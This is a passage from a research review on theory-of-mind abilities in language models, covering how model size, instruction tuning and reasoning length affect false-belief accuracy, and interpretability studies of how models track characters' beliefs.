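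Rivière and colleagues tested their OLMo 2 models after each stage. The 13B model's accuracy hardly changed on passages ending in "thinks", so post-training did not correct its errors about characters who had watched the move. Its accuracy did clearly improve on false-belief passages ending in an action, which best test reasoning about minds.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the effects of post-training varied with model size. On false beliefs, the smaller OLMo 2 models improved somewhat, mainly from instruction tuning and preference tuning. The 32B model gained least, but it had the least room to improve because it already scored highest on these passages. On true beliefs, post-training mostly made little difference, but the 32B model got much worse, and so did the 1B model after an action.

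They suggest that the 32B model has learned the standard plot so well that it ignores details that depart from it. That would explain why extra training did little to improve its handling of false beliefs, but not why its handling of true beliefs got worse. Post-training may have strengthened the model's tendency to expect a character to be mistaken.

In their regression on all 17 models, instruction tuning raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.33 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.57), and by another 0.37 (0.02 to 0.72) when the passage ends in an action. Like their estimate for size, the 0.33 probably applies only to false beliefs after "thinks". If so, a base model that was right on 80% of those passages would rise to about 85%, and one that was right on 30% of the false-belief passages ending in an action would rise to about 46%. Both intervals come close to zero, so the real gains could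 be much smaller. Models with further training for reasoning, by contrast, improve on false beliefs after "thinks" but not after an action.

These mixed effects help explain why instruction tuning had no significant effect in the study of 41 models. An average over all four types of passage would hide a gain on one type that came with a loss on another. The test format may also have contributed slightly. Trott and colleagues had asked every model to complete a sentence, although instruction-tuned models learn to answer questions. When they instead asked the 21 instruction-tuned models questions such as "Where does David think the wine is?", average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

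### Does training to cooperate help?

A more ambitious explanation is that post-training might strengthen a model's ability to take another's perspective, which theory of mind tests require. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, point out that children grow up being rewarded for communicating cooperatively, which requires them to consider what the other person knows and wants. Instruction tuning similarly rewards a model for replies that suit the user.

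One study compared 11 models with 73 children aged seven to ten. It used first-order and second-order false-belief stories, a set of stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm, and true-or-false questions about nested mental states. None of the four base models reached the children's level on average. The models that approached or exceeded it were all large and instruction-tuned, and GPT-4 scored far higher than the rest.

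This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the two groups of models differed in more than instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned group included GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2, whose sizes were undisclosed, and GPT-4 was probably the largest model in the study. The base models had to complete sentences, while the instruction-tuned models answered questions much like those the children were asked.

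The study includes two pairs of base and instruction-tuned models of similar size, and neither pair shows a consistent gain from instruction tuning. On the first-order false-belief story, the base GPT-3 model did better than the children, while its instruction-tuned successor, text-davinci-003, scored low. On the stories about lies and jokes, the successor did better. Falcon 7B's instruction-tuned version failed every second-order question, while the base version answered some correctly. The difference in prompts also affects these comparisons. On the 192 passages, by contrast, instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 had beaten the base GPT-3 model of the same size by 13 points.

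The children's scores also set a low standard for comparison. The seven- and eight-year-olds earned 45% of the points on the first-order story, though most children that age would be expected to succeed on it. They had to read the story on a screen, type their answers and explain them, and the explanation was worth two of the three points.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who include van Duijn, later tested the hypothesis on base and post-trained versions of the same models. If post-training improved perspective-taking in general, models should get better at recognizing both when characters are right and when they are wrong. OLMo 2 13B comes closest to this pattern, since its false-belief accuracy rose while its true-belief accuracy held roughly steady. The researchers call the answer nuanced, but that is generous because OLMo 2 32B is a counterexample.

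### Unknown sizes and better algorithms

These results make it hard to use size to predict what the best commercial models can do, even if their sizes were known. The sizes usually aren't known, though outsiders sometimes guess them from prices. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, infers that Anthropic's Mythos model is about five times larger than its predecessor because its price is roughly five times higher. But a company can raise a price for other reasons, such as strong demand.

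Companies sometimes disclose how much computation they used in training, but that figure does not determine a model's size either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. By the six-operations rule, 10²⁶ operations could train a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion parameters on about 83 trillion. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that better algorithms accounted for a large part of the recent growth in capabilities.

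Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly algorithms improve. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed this relationship:

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation, and b reflects the quality of the training method, including the data. Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, the training method is the same and only the amount of computation varies, so the slope of the line gives k. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

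e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with one thirty-sixth of the computation. If the saving were split evenly between parameters and tokens, the new model would have a sixth as many parameters as the old one. Models from different years would be scattered on a chart of accuracy against size, even if size had a regular effect within each year.

The factor of 6 is very uncertain. The three Llama families give values from 4 to 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests a factor of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. That estimate includes post-training and is based on how little compute developers needed to match a level that others had already reached. Neither estimate is specific to theory of mind. The benchmarks Ho and colleagues used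 probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and progress on social tasks could be faster or slower.

Pretraining loss may be a better guide to a model's ability than parameter count. OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss curves for their models in late 2026, and Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not capture what post-training adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the two models are 0.74 units apart, more than a year of progress at the rate of the leading models.

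## How belief representations inside the network change with size

A language model computes its answer in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and later layers build on them. If larger models track characters' beliefs better, the difference should be detectable in their activations. Researchers have tried to read characters' beliefs from the activations, and have altered the activations to see whether the model's answer changes.

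### Noor's milk pitcher

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict one fact from them. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on stories from BigToM, a set of theory of mind tests. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in another. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher and labelled it twice, once by what is true in the story and once by what Noor believes.

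| Noor and the swap | Statement: the pitcher contains... | All-knowing view | Noor's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw it | almond milk | true | true |
| Saw it | oat milk | false | false |
| Missed it | almond milk | true | false |
| Missed it | oat milk | false | true |

A linear probe turns the activations at the last token into a probability that the statement is true:

probability = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

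Here x is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. In a made-up example with two activations, x = (0.8, −0.3), w = (2, 1) and b = −0.3. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, so the probe outputs "true". The researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, leaving the language model unchanged, and then test the probe on other examples.

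Noor's view is harder for such a probe than the all-knowing view. The all-knowing label depends only on whether the statement matches the pitcher, while Noor's label also depends on whether she saw the swap. If she missed it, her label is the opposite of the all-knowing one. A probe given only those two facts could only compute a weighted sum of them, and no weights would get more than three of the four rows right. Accuracy well above 75% therefore suggests that the network has already combined the facts.

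Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The probes accurately decoded the all-knowing view from many heads. Most did no better than guessing on the character's view, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

### From 70 million to 70 billion parameters

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the experiment on 12 models, using the combined activations of each layer instead of single heads. They tested base and chat versions of Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, five base Pythia models from 70M to 12B, and an instruction-tuned Pythia 6.9B.

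Size made little difference to the all-knowing view. Even Pythia 70M reached 95%, and the larger models came close to 100%. This fits how OLMo 2 13B developed during training, when it learned to answer most of the questions about plain facts before those about beliefs.

Probe accuracy on the character's view rose with model size. For the base Llama-2 models, the best probe's accuracy was a little over 60% at 7B and nearly 90% at 70B. Pythia 12B reached only about 60%, well behind Llama-2 13B. The researchers attribute this gap to training data, since Llama-2 trained on nearly seven times as many tokens.

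Post-training mattered more than size in the smaller models. The best probe for the chat version of Llama-2 was more accurate than the best probe for the base version by 20 points at 7B, 11.2 at 13B and 5 at 70B. The 7B chat model also did better than the 13B base model. Going from 7B to 70B raised accuracy 15 points less in the chat models than in the base models, so a size trend measured on base models would overstate the effect of size in chat models.

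The exact shape of the trend is uncertain. Bortoletto and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to the base Llama-2 models and a straight line to the chat models, but each fit uses only three points. The Pythia curve starts near 20%, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so most of its rise does not show beliefs becoming readable. The researchers attribute similar scores in the early layers of all the models to overfitting, in which the probes learn accidental features of their training examples. The table about Noor shows how this could push accuracy below chance, because a linear probe that fits any three of the rows will get the fourth one wrong.

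Larger models also have more activations per layer (8,192 in Llama-2 70B against 512 in Pythia 70M), which gives a probe more chances to find a pattern by luck. To test for this, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) shuffled the labels and retrained the probes in the later conference version of their paper. Accuracy fell to chance at every model size, so the extra activations alone did not produce the original result. The probes also kept most of their original accuracy when the researchers compressed the activations to far fewer numbers.

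Even at 70B, the readings of the character's view depended on wording. Accuracy generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement, added an unrelated statement from another story, or specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. It rose when they stated outright in the story what Noor believed at the start. The same changes barely affected accuracy for the all-knowing view, which stayed at around 95% or higher.

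### Readable but unused

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers train the probe's own weights specifically to find that information, and the network's later layers may not use the same pattern.

Llama-2 70B seems to be an example of this. The character's belief was 5 points more readable in the chat model than in the base model, but the chat model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story right only 56% of the time, compared with 78% for the base model. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, which compared the probabilities of the possible answers and may have favored base models.

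Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give a more direct example. A typical prompt reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It then ends with either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". A probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the two colour tokens distinguished the belief from the reality with perfect accuracy.

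The researchers then searched those activations for a small set of directions that, when copied from one prompt into another, would change the colour the model attributes to Anna. These directions changed the model's answer about the real colour almost as strongly, at 87% to 95% of full effect in three models. So they store a colour without marking it as believed or real, although a probe can read that distinction from the same activations. The probe may only have been detecting the word "believes" earlier in the sentence.

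The model selects between belief and reality at the end of the prompt, using a separate set of directions that Steele and colleagues call a router. When they removed it from OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This kind of evidence is stronger than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model depends on what the researchers removed.

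Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the directions their probes found affect the model's answers. The unmodified Mistral-7B answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story correctly 31% of the time. When the researchers pushed its activations towards the pattern for false statements that the character believes, the score rose to 58%, compared with 32% for a push in a random direction. Accuracy on false beliefs doubled from 33% to 66%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%.

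Bortoletto and colleagues got larger gains by adding a vector built much like Kouwenhoven and colleagues' "think" vector, from the average difference between activations for right and wrong belief statements. It raised Llama-2 13B chat's score from 47% to 91%. But every model also improved on control stories in which nothing relevant changes, so some of the gain may come from the vector helping models pick right answers of any kind.

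Some of the gains in this experiment probably have nothing to do with beliefs. Several base models, including Llama-2 7B and Pythia 12B, scored 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on getting both right. Each must therefore have answered the same stories correctly in both versions, even though the correct belief differs between versions. These models probably always chose the answer in the same position. The probe-based method often raised all three scores to 54%, roughly what a model would score by always choosing the other position.

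### How a lookback finds the coffee

To find out how a model computes its answer, researchers need to follow the information from the story to the last token. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In a story like theirs, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

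The model reads the story before it knows what the question will be. According to Prakash and colleagues, it handles this by attaching tags to the words and looking them up later:

1. In layers 20 to 34, Bob and the bottle carry tags for "first character" and "first object", and Carla and the cup carry tags for "second character" and "second object".
2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of these tags are present at the drinks. The word "coffee" now has the tags of Carla and the cup, along with its own tag, "second drink".
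3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their tags also reach the last token. Attention heads there match them to the copies at "coffee" and bring back the tag "second drink", but not yet the word.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "second drink" to find the word itself, and answers "coffee".

The researchers call each lookup a lookback. It works because the same tag appears both beside the stored information and where the model needs that information.

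In the researchers' best evidence, they took a second story, which had the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, and where the answer was "tea". They copied the activations at its last token into the model's run on the original story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the last token already held the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", as they had predicted, although that is the right answer to neither story. The copied activations held the tag "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

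Another lookback handles what characters see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model gives that sentence its own tag, which it later matches when processing the question. In layers 24 to 31, swapping only the sentence's activations or only the later tokens' activations did not change the answer, but swapping both did. This result is expected if the model matches two copies of the tag. Because each story had only two characters, the researchers could not establish exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

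The experiments used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so they describe how it succeeds but not why it sometimes fails. Without the sentence about observing, the stories also test whether the model recognizes that a character doesn't know something, which is different from holding a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the same mechanism appears in BigToM, where characters do hold false beliefs.

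### Beliefs, photographs and code

The attention heads that Sahin and colleagues found respond to any mismatch with the world and help a model choose between an outdated location and the current one. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The third version is a short Python program, in which `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes if the command was `b = a.copy()`, but changes along with `a` if it was `b = a`.

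The researchers took pairs of prompts and copied the output of each of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's 1,920 attention heads, one at a time, from one prompt to the other. Some pairs had the same answer but differed in whether the belief was out of date, and others differed only in the answer. The first difference depended mostly on heads in layers 29 to 35, and the second on heads in layers 36 to 46, near the end of the network. The earlier group detects whether the belief is out of date, and the later group retrieves the answer. When a pair differed in both ways, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (a correlation of 0.98).

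The overlap between the three tasks was large but incomplete. The correlation between the heads' effects was 0.76 for beliefs and photographs and 0.87 for beliefs and code. The researchers also measured how a mismatch changed these heads' outputs in one task and added that change in another. In the belief stories, the change taken from photographs pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more strongly than the one taken from beliefs, and the change from code was 75% as strong. Transfer in other directions was weaker. In the code task, for example, the changes from beliefs and photographs had less than 40% of the effect of code's own.

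The mismatch signal seems to work by directing attention. On false-belief prompts, the later heads attend mainly to the old location. When the researchers removed the signal just before those heads, their attention moved to the current location. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal selects whether to look up the old or the current version, and that a lookback then fetches the word.

In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location always comes first in the text, so a signal for "outdated" could instead be a signal for "mentioned first". The Python programs separate the two, and in them the signal matched whether the copy was out of date much more closely than it matched the copy's position.

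### Changing one parameter in 100,000

*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) at first seems to suggest, by contrast, that part of the network is specific to theory of mind. The researchers estimated how much a small change to each parameter would hurt performance on false-belief tasks. They excluded parameters that were also important for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced the remaining sensitive parameters, as few as 0.001% of the model, with average values and tested the model on Kosinski's stories.

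| Model | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 43% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 62% | 63% |

Changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect. Petrova's (2025) news report on the study, *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, describes the set as specialized for social reasoning.

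The other results do not support that description. The same changes made models worse at copying a text, and most of the models also did worse on general exam questions. The changes also reduced accuracy on questions that do not involve false beliefs. Qwen2 7B improved slightly on false beliefs about a container's contents, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 53% on controls where the character knows what is inside.

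Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these models encode word order. Most of the models use rotary position embedding, and the sensitive parameters affect the activations this method relies on most. Jamba does not use it, and its accuracy did not fall. A model that encodes word order poorly will naturally do badly on stories about moved objects. The experiment shows that false-belief answers depend on these parameters, but not that the parameters hold information specific to minds.

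The drops are also a little inflated, because the researchers tried several amounts of change for each model and reported the one that lowered accuracy most. Accuracy in the Llama models fell by 12 points at 1B, 8 at 3B and 13 at 8B, which shows no clear trend with size.

### What general machinery would mean for scaling

If models use tags, lookups and mismatch detection for many kinds of text, then training on any of that text should improve these mechanisms. Social reasoning should then improve along with general reasoning, and there would be no reason to expect theory of mind to appear at a separate size. Researchers could test this in a family of open-weight models. Accuracy on false-belief and outdated-photograph tasks should start to rise at about the same model size, and the same attention heads should become important for both.

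Accuracy on belief questions and factual questions can improve together but at different rates. Suppose a false-belief answer requires three steps: registering who saw the object move, detecting the mismatch between belief and reality, and retrieving the old location. If each step works 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only 34% of the time. If each works 90% of the time, all three work 73% of the time. Accuracy on a factual question that needs only one of the steps would rise from 70% to 90%. Belief questions would therefore lag well behind factual ones in small models even if every step relied on general abilities rather than ones specific to beliefs.

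In the probe results, the character's view lags behind the all-knowing view. Probes can read the all-knowing view in models with 70M parameters, but their reading of the character's view is still improving at 70B. The conversations in *XToM* showed a similar gap in both Llama models.

A belief-tracking mechanism that works on simple stories can evidently fail on complicated ones. Prakash and colleagues found working lookbacks in Llama-3-70B, but Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which the closely related Llama-3.1-70B got 0% on a set of difficult stories. Sclar's team selected those stories because they were hard for models, so the score is not typical.

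The causal studies can't show how the machinery develops with size, because each covers only a few models.

| Study | Models examined internally |
|---|---|
| Steele and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B |
| Prakash and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B |
| Sahin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 2 27B |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama and Qwen models from 1B to 8B, Jamba 1.5 Mini |

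Except for Wu and colleagues, these researchers worked mainly with models that could already do the task. Steele and colleagues chose 7B as their smallest size for that reason. In a preliminary test, two characters paint a cup different colours, a third sees only one of them do it, and the model must say what colour the third character thinks the cup is. Three 3B models failed and three 7B models succeeded. Qwen2.5 3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which character painted last, a sign that it was partly repeating the most recent colour.

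Only the Qwen family appears at both sizes in that comparison, and Steele and colleagues found that instruction tuning and examples in the prompt also shift the boundary. Some of the 3B models may therefore have had the router and the stored colour without using them reliably. Researchers could test this by looking for both in a 3B model that fails.

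## Nested beliefs and longer reasoning

Nearly all the results so far concern what one character believes. Questions about nested beliefs, such as where Lucas thinks Alexander thinks an object is, require a model to track what several people saw. Writing out the steps should help most on these questions, so a small model that reasons at length might match a larger one that answers immediately.

### The green pepper

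The best-known test of nested beliefs is Hi-ToM (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a set of computer-generated stories. In one story, Sophia, Jacob, Lily, Lucas and Alexander are in a bathroom, where a green pepper is in a blue suitcase. They leave one at a time, in that order. Before leaving, Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle, Lily moves it to a green pantry, and Alexander moves it back to the blue suitcase. Jacob and Lucas don't touch it. Each person sees everything until they leave and nothing afterwards.

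| Order | Question | Events that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the pepper really? | all | blue suitcase |
| 1 | Where does Alexander think it is? | all, since he left last | blue suitcase |
| 2 | Where does Lucas think Alexander thinks it is? | until Lucas left | green pantry |
| 3 | Where does Jacob think Lucas thinks Alexander thinks it is? | until Jacob left | blue bottle |
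| 4 | Where does Sophia think Jacob thinks Lucas thinks Alexander thinks it is? | until Sophia left | blue bottle |

Each extra name requires another pass through the story to remove the events that person missed. For example, Lucas left before Alexander moved the pepper, so he assumes Alexander still thinks it is in the pantry. Errors can build up over these passes, so accuracy should fall as the number of nested beliefs rises.

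Half of the Hi-ToM stories also contain lies. Suppose Lucas later tells everyone that the pepper is in a red bottle. Under the rules that come with each story, people tend to believe a speaker who left the room after they did. Sophia, Jacob and Lily would believe him, but Alexander would not. Most stories are longer than this one, with up to three rounds of moves, and the model must choose from 15 containers.

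### Accuracy by order

In June 2023, GPT-4 answered 59% of the questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude-instant 46%, and GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Guanaco 65B about 32% each. Guanaco is the only one of the four with a published size, so these results cannot show whether size helps.

He et al. report that accuracy fell from nearly perfect on factual questions to nearly zero on fourth-order questions. They used a strict score that counts an answer only if the model also got every lower-order question about the same story right. Like Kosinski's rule for a solved task, this scoring magnifies the effect of single errors. When each question counted separately, GPT-4 stayed above 20% at fourth order.

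GPT-4 often stopped at first-order reasoning when a question required second-order reasoning, like the children in Arslan and colleagues' study. It gave the same answer to the first-order and second-order questions 72% of the time, although the correct answers were the same only 31% of the time.

Results for models of known size suggest that size helps less with nested beliefs than with easier questions. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models before any extra training. Accuracy rose from 30% with the 0.5B model to 52% with the 7B model on Hi-ToM as a whole, but only from 24% to 29% on a separate set of fourth-order questions.

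### Five orders against adults

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* by Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) describes another test, with seven human-written stories of about 200 words each and 140 true-or-false statements, half about mental states and half about facts. For comparison, 29,259 adults in the UK each judged one statement. The researchers count the reader's own mental state as the first order, so this report lists their orders 2 to 6 as 1 to 5.

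| Order | PaLM (540B) | Flan-PaLM (540B) | GPT-3.5 (175B) | GPT-4 (undisclosed) | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| 2 | 55% | 95% | 52% | 95% | 93% |
| 3 | 59% | 79% | 57% | 73% | 82% |
| 4 | 61% | 77% | 59% | 82% | 98% |
| 5 | 57% | 71% | 41% | 93% | 82% |
| All | 59% | 84% | 52% | 89% | 90% |

Street and colleagues write that GPT-4 outperformed adults at the highest order, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test. Each order has only 14 statements, which the models judged under four slightly different conditions, so the 11-point gap amounts to six answers out of 56.

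The researchers scored adults by the majority's answer to each statement. If 70% of people judged a statement correctly, it received full credit, so a typical adult probably scored below 90%.

Accuracy does not fall steadily as the order of belief rises, either for GPT-4 or for the adults. The test has so few statements that a couple of unusually hard ones could cause the dip at third order. A true-or-false statement can also be easier than Hi-ToM's choice of 15 containers, because a random guess is right half the time.

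PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the same size and differ only in instruction tuning, which raised accuracy by 25 points. A smaller Google model, the 35B LaMDA, answered "true" to everything. The researchers suggest that models may develop a potential for theory of mind between 175B and 540B parameters and may need fine-tuning to realize it. A fixed threshold in that range seems unlikely because OLMo 2 13B later matched a 175B GPT-3 model on the 192 passages, although those passages test only first-order beliefs.

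### Switching reasoning on

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models on Hi-ToM and two other tests to see whether models do better when they reason at length before answering. The Qwen3 models give the cleanest comparison because users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. The table shows accuracy on Hi-ToM.

| Model | Reasoning | Order 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
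|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | off | 85% | 67% | 53% | 38% | 37% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | on | 85% | 68% | 42% | 25% | 21% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | off | 97% | 63% | 55% | 38% | 40% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | on | 100% | 78% | 60% | 58% | 45% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | off | 98% | 65% | 60% | 63% | 61% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | on | 99% | 76% | 51% | 29% | 20% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | off | 98% | 69% | 57% | 41% | 38% | 60.7% |
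| o3 | on | 100% | 91% | 73% | 63% | 47% | 74.7% |

With reasoning off, the 32B Qwen3 model did better than the 8B model on factual questions, but the two were within 4 points of each other at every order of belief. With reasoning on, the 32B model was 20 points ahead overall. Reasoning helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one, so at face value it does not make up for a smaller size.

On first-order questions, reasoning helped in every pair. The large losses came at higher orders, where DeepSeek-R1 fell far behind DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same developer that does not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 also did worse when it reasoned more, scoring 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation itself harms performance on complex theory of mind questions.

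### Answers that ran out of room

Gong and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. English text averages roughly four to five characters per token, so the limit is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM peak in that same range. Many of them were probably cut off before R1 reached a conclusion. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

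Their other results fit this explanation. Higher-order questions take longer to work through, so more responses would hit the limit. o3 at high effort would also hit it more often if the limit covered its hidden reasoning.

Stopping Qwen3 8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and making it answer raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning. The first 1,500 tokens would not have helped this much if the reasoning had been leading the model astray.

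That score is also higher than the 32B model's in either mode, which suggests that a well-chosen limit on reasoning can make up for a fourfold difference in size on this test. The comparison slightly favors the 8B model, because the researchers tried several limits and highlighted the best result. The 32B model might also have improved with a limit.

Removing the 15 answer options raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3 8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without reasoning, the 8B model fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues argue that reasoning models look for an option they can justify instead of working out the answer. The transcripts include some examples of this, but checking 15 options also uses up tokens, so the token limit may account for part of the gain.

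Shorter reasoning clearly helped. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3 32B with its built-in reasoning off rose from 52.5% to 64.7%. (These starting scores are a few points below those in the table, so small differences between set-ups mean little.)

The case against long reasoning is stronger on ToMATO, which asks about the thoughts and feelings of people in a conversation. R1's errors there are less concentrated at one length, yet every reasoning model scored lower than its counterpart, by 0.5 to 5.7 points. On ToMBench, the source of the stories in *OmniToM*, every reasoning model scored higher, by 0.6 to 5.5 points. Reasoning therefore seems to raise or lower scores only slightly on these tests. The Hi-ToM results show that models can fail to finish within a tight limit, which is a weakness, but they do not show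 that thinking longer makes nested beliefs harder to follow. Running the test again with a much higher limit and counting the unfinished answers would settle whether it does.

### Reasoning about altered stories

Reasoning looks more useful in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* by de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026). The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini, and Claude with thinking on and off. They wrote 14 new items based on Ullman's alterations, so the models could not have seen them in training.

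Claude earned 71% of the points with thinking on and 50% with it off. GPT-5 earned 68%, and R1 and Grok each earned 64%. In one item, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

De Haan and colleagues argue from cases like this that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. That is plausible, but 14 items and one model tested with and without thinking are not enough to establish it. The researchers also acknowledge that Claude without thinking is not a base model. They suggest drawing many answers from a base model and from its reasoning version. If the base model eventually solved the same problems, reasoning would have improved reliability without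 adding a new ability.

There were some items that no model answered correctly. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu should be able to see the flower when he comes back, so the expected answer is that he will look on the suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" in the summary of its thinking and answered "the chest". The item is a little unfair, because Adu might well look at the chest before he notices the flower.

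De Haan and colleagues also present results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025. One set separates false beliefs from true ones and comes from a reworded version of ToMi, a test with stories about moved objects.

| Model | Reasoning effort | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
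| o3-mini | medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini | high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1 | low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1 | medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1 | high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's average score was almost unchanged, but it answered much more often as if the character were mistaken. OLMo 2 also did this more at 13B than at 7B. More effort improved o1's accuracy on true beliefs, though it remained below 50%. Some reasoning models instead tend to answer as if the character is right. For example, an early version of QwQ 32B scored 27.5% on false beliefs and 90% on true ones.

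These results weaken the claim that reasoning makes models robust. Reasoning seems to help models detect details in altered stories, but it does not reliably stop them from favouring one type of answer.

### Training small models on the tests

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so several teams have tried using it to train small models on theory of mind questions. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards it for a correct answer in the right format. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning makes sense.

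Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions, none of them fourth-order. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models to give the correct answers without reasoning. The table shows accuracy on fourth-order questions.

| Size | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24% | 86% | 88% |
| 1.5B | 25% | 89% | 86% |
| 3B | 28% | 88% | 93% |
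| 7B | 29% | 83% | 94% |

After training, even the 0.5B model scored far above GPT-4o's 46%, and scores varied little with model size. But the smaller models' reasoning nearly disappeared. Responses from the 1.5B model became 88% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%. The two smallest models often repeated their final answer or echoed the prompt.

The 7B models kept writing longer explanations, and these contained useful information. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 31% to 77% when it was given the reasoning from a long-context 7B model, with the concluding sentence removed. Reasoning from the 3B model raised it to only 56%. But training on answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning, so a model evidently doesn't need to write out its reasoning to do well on these questions.

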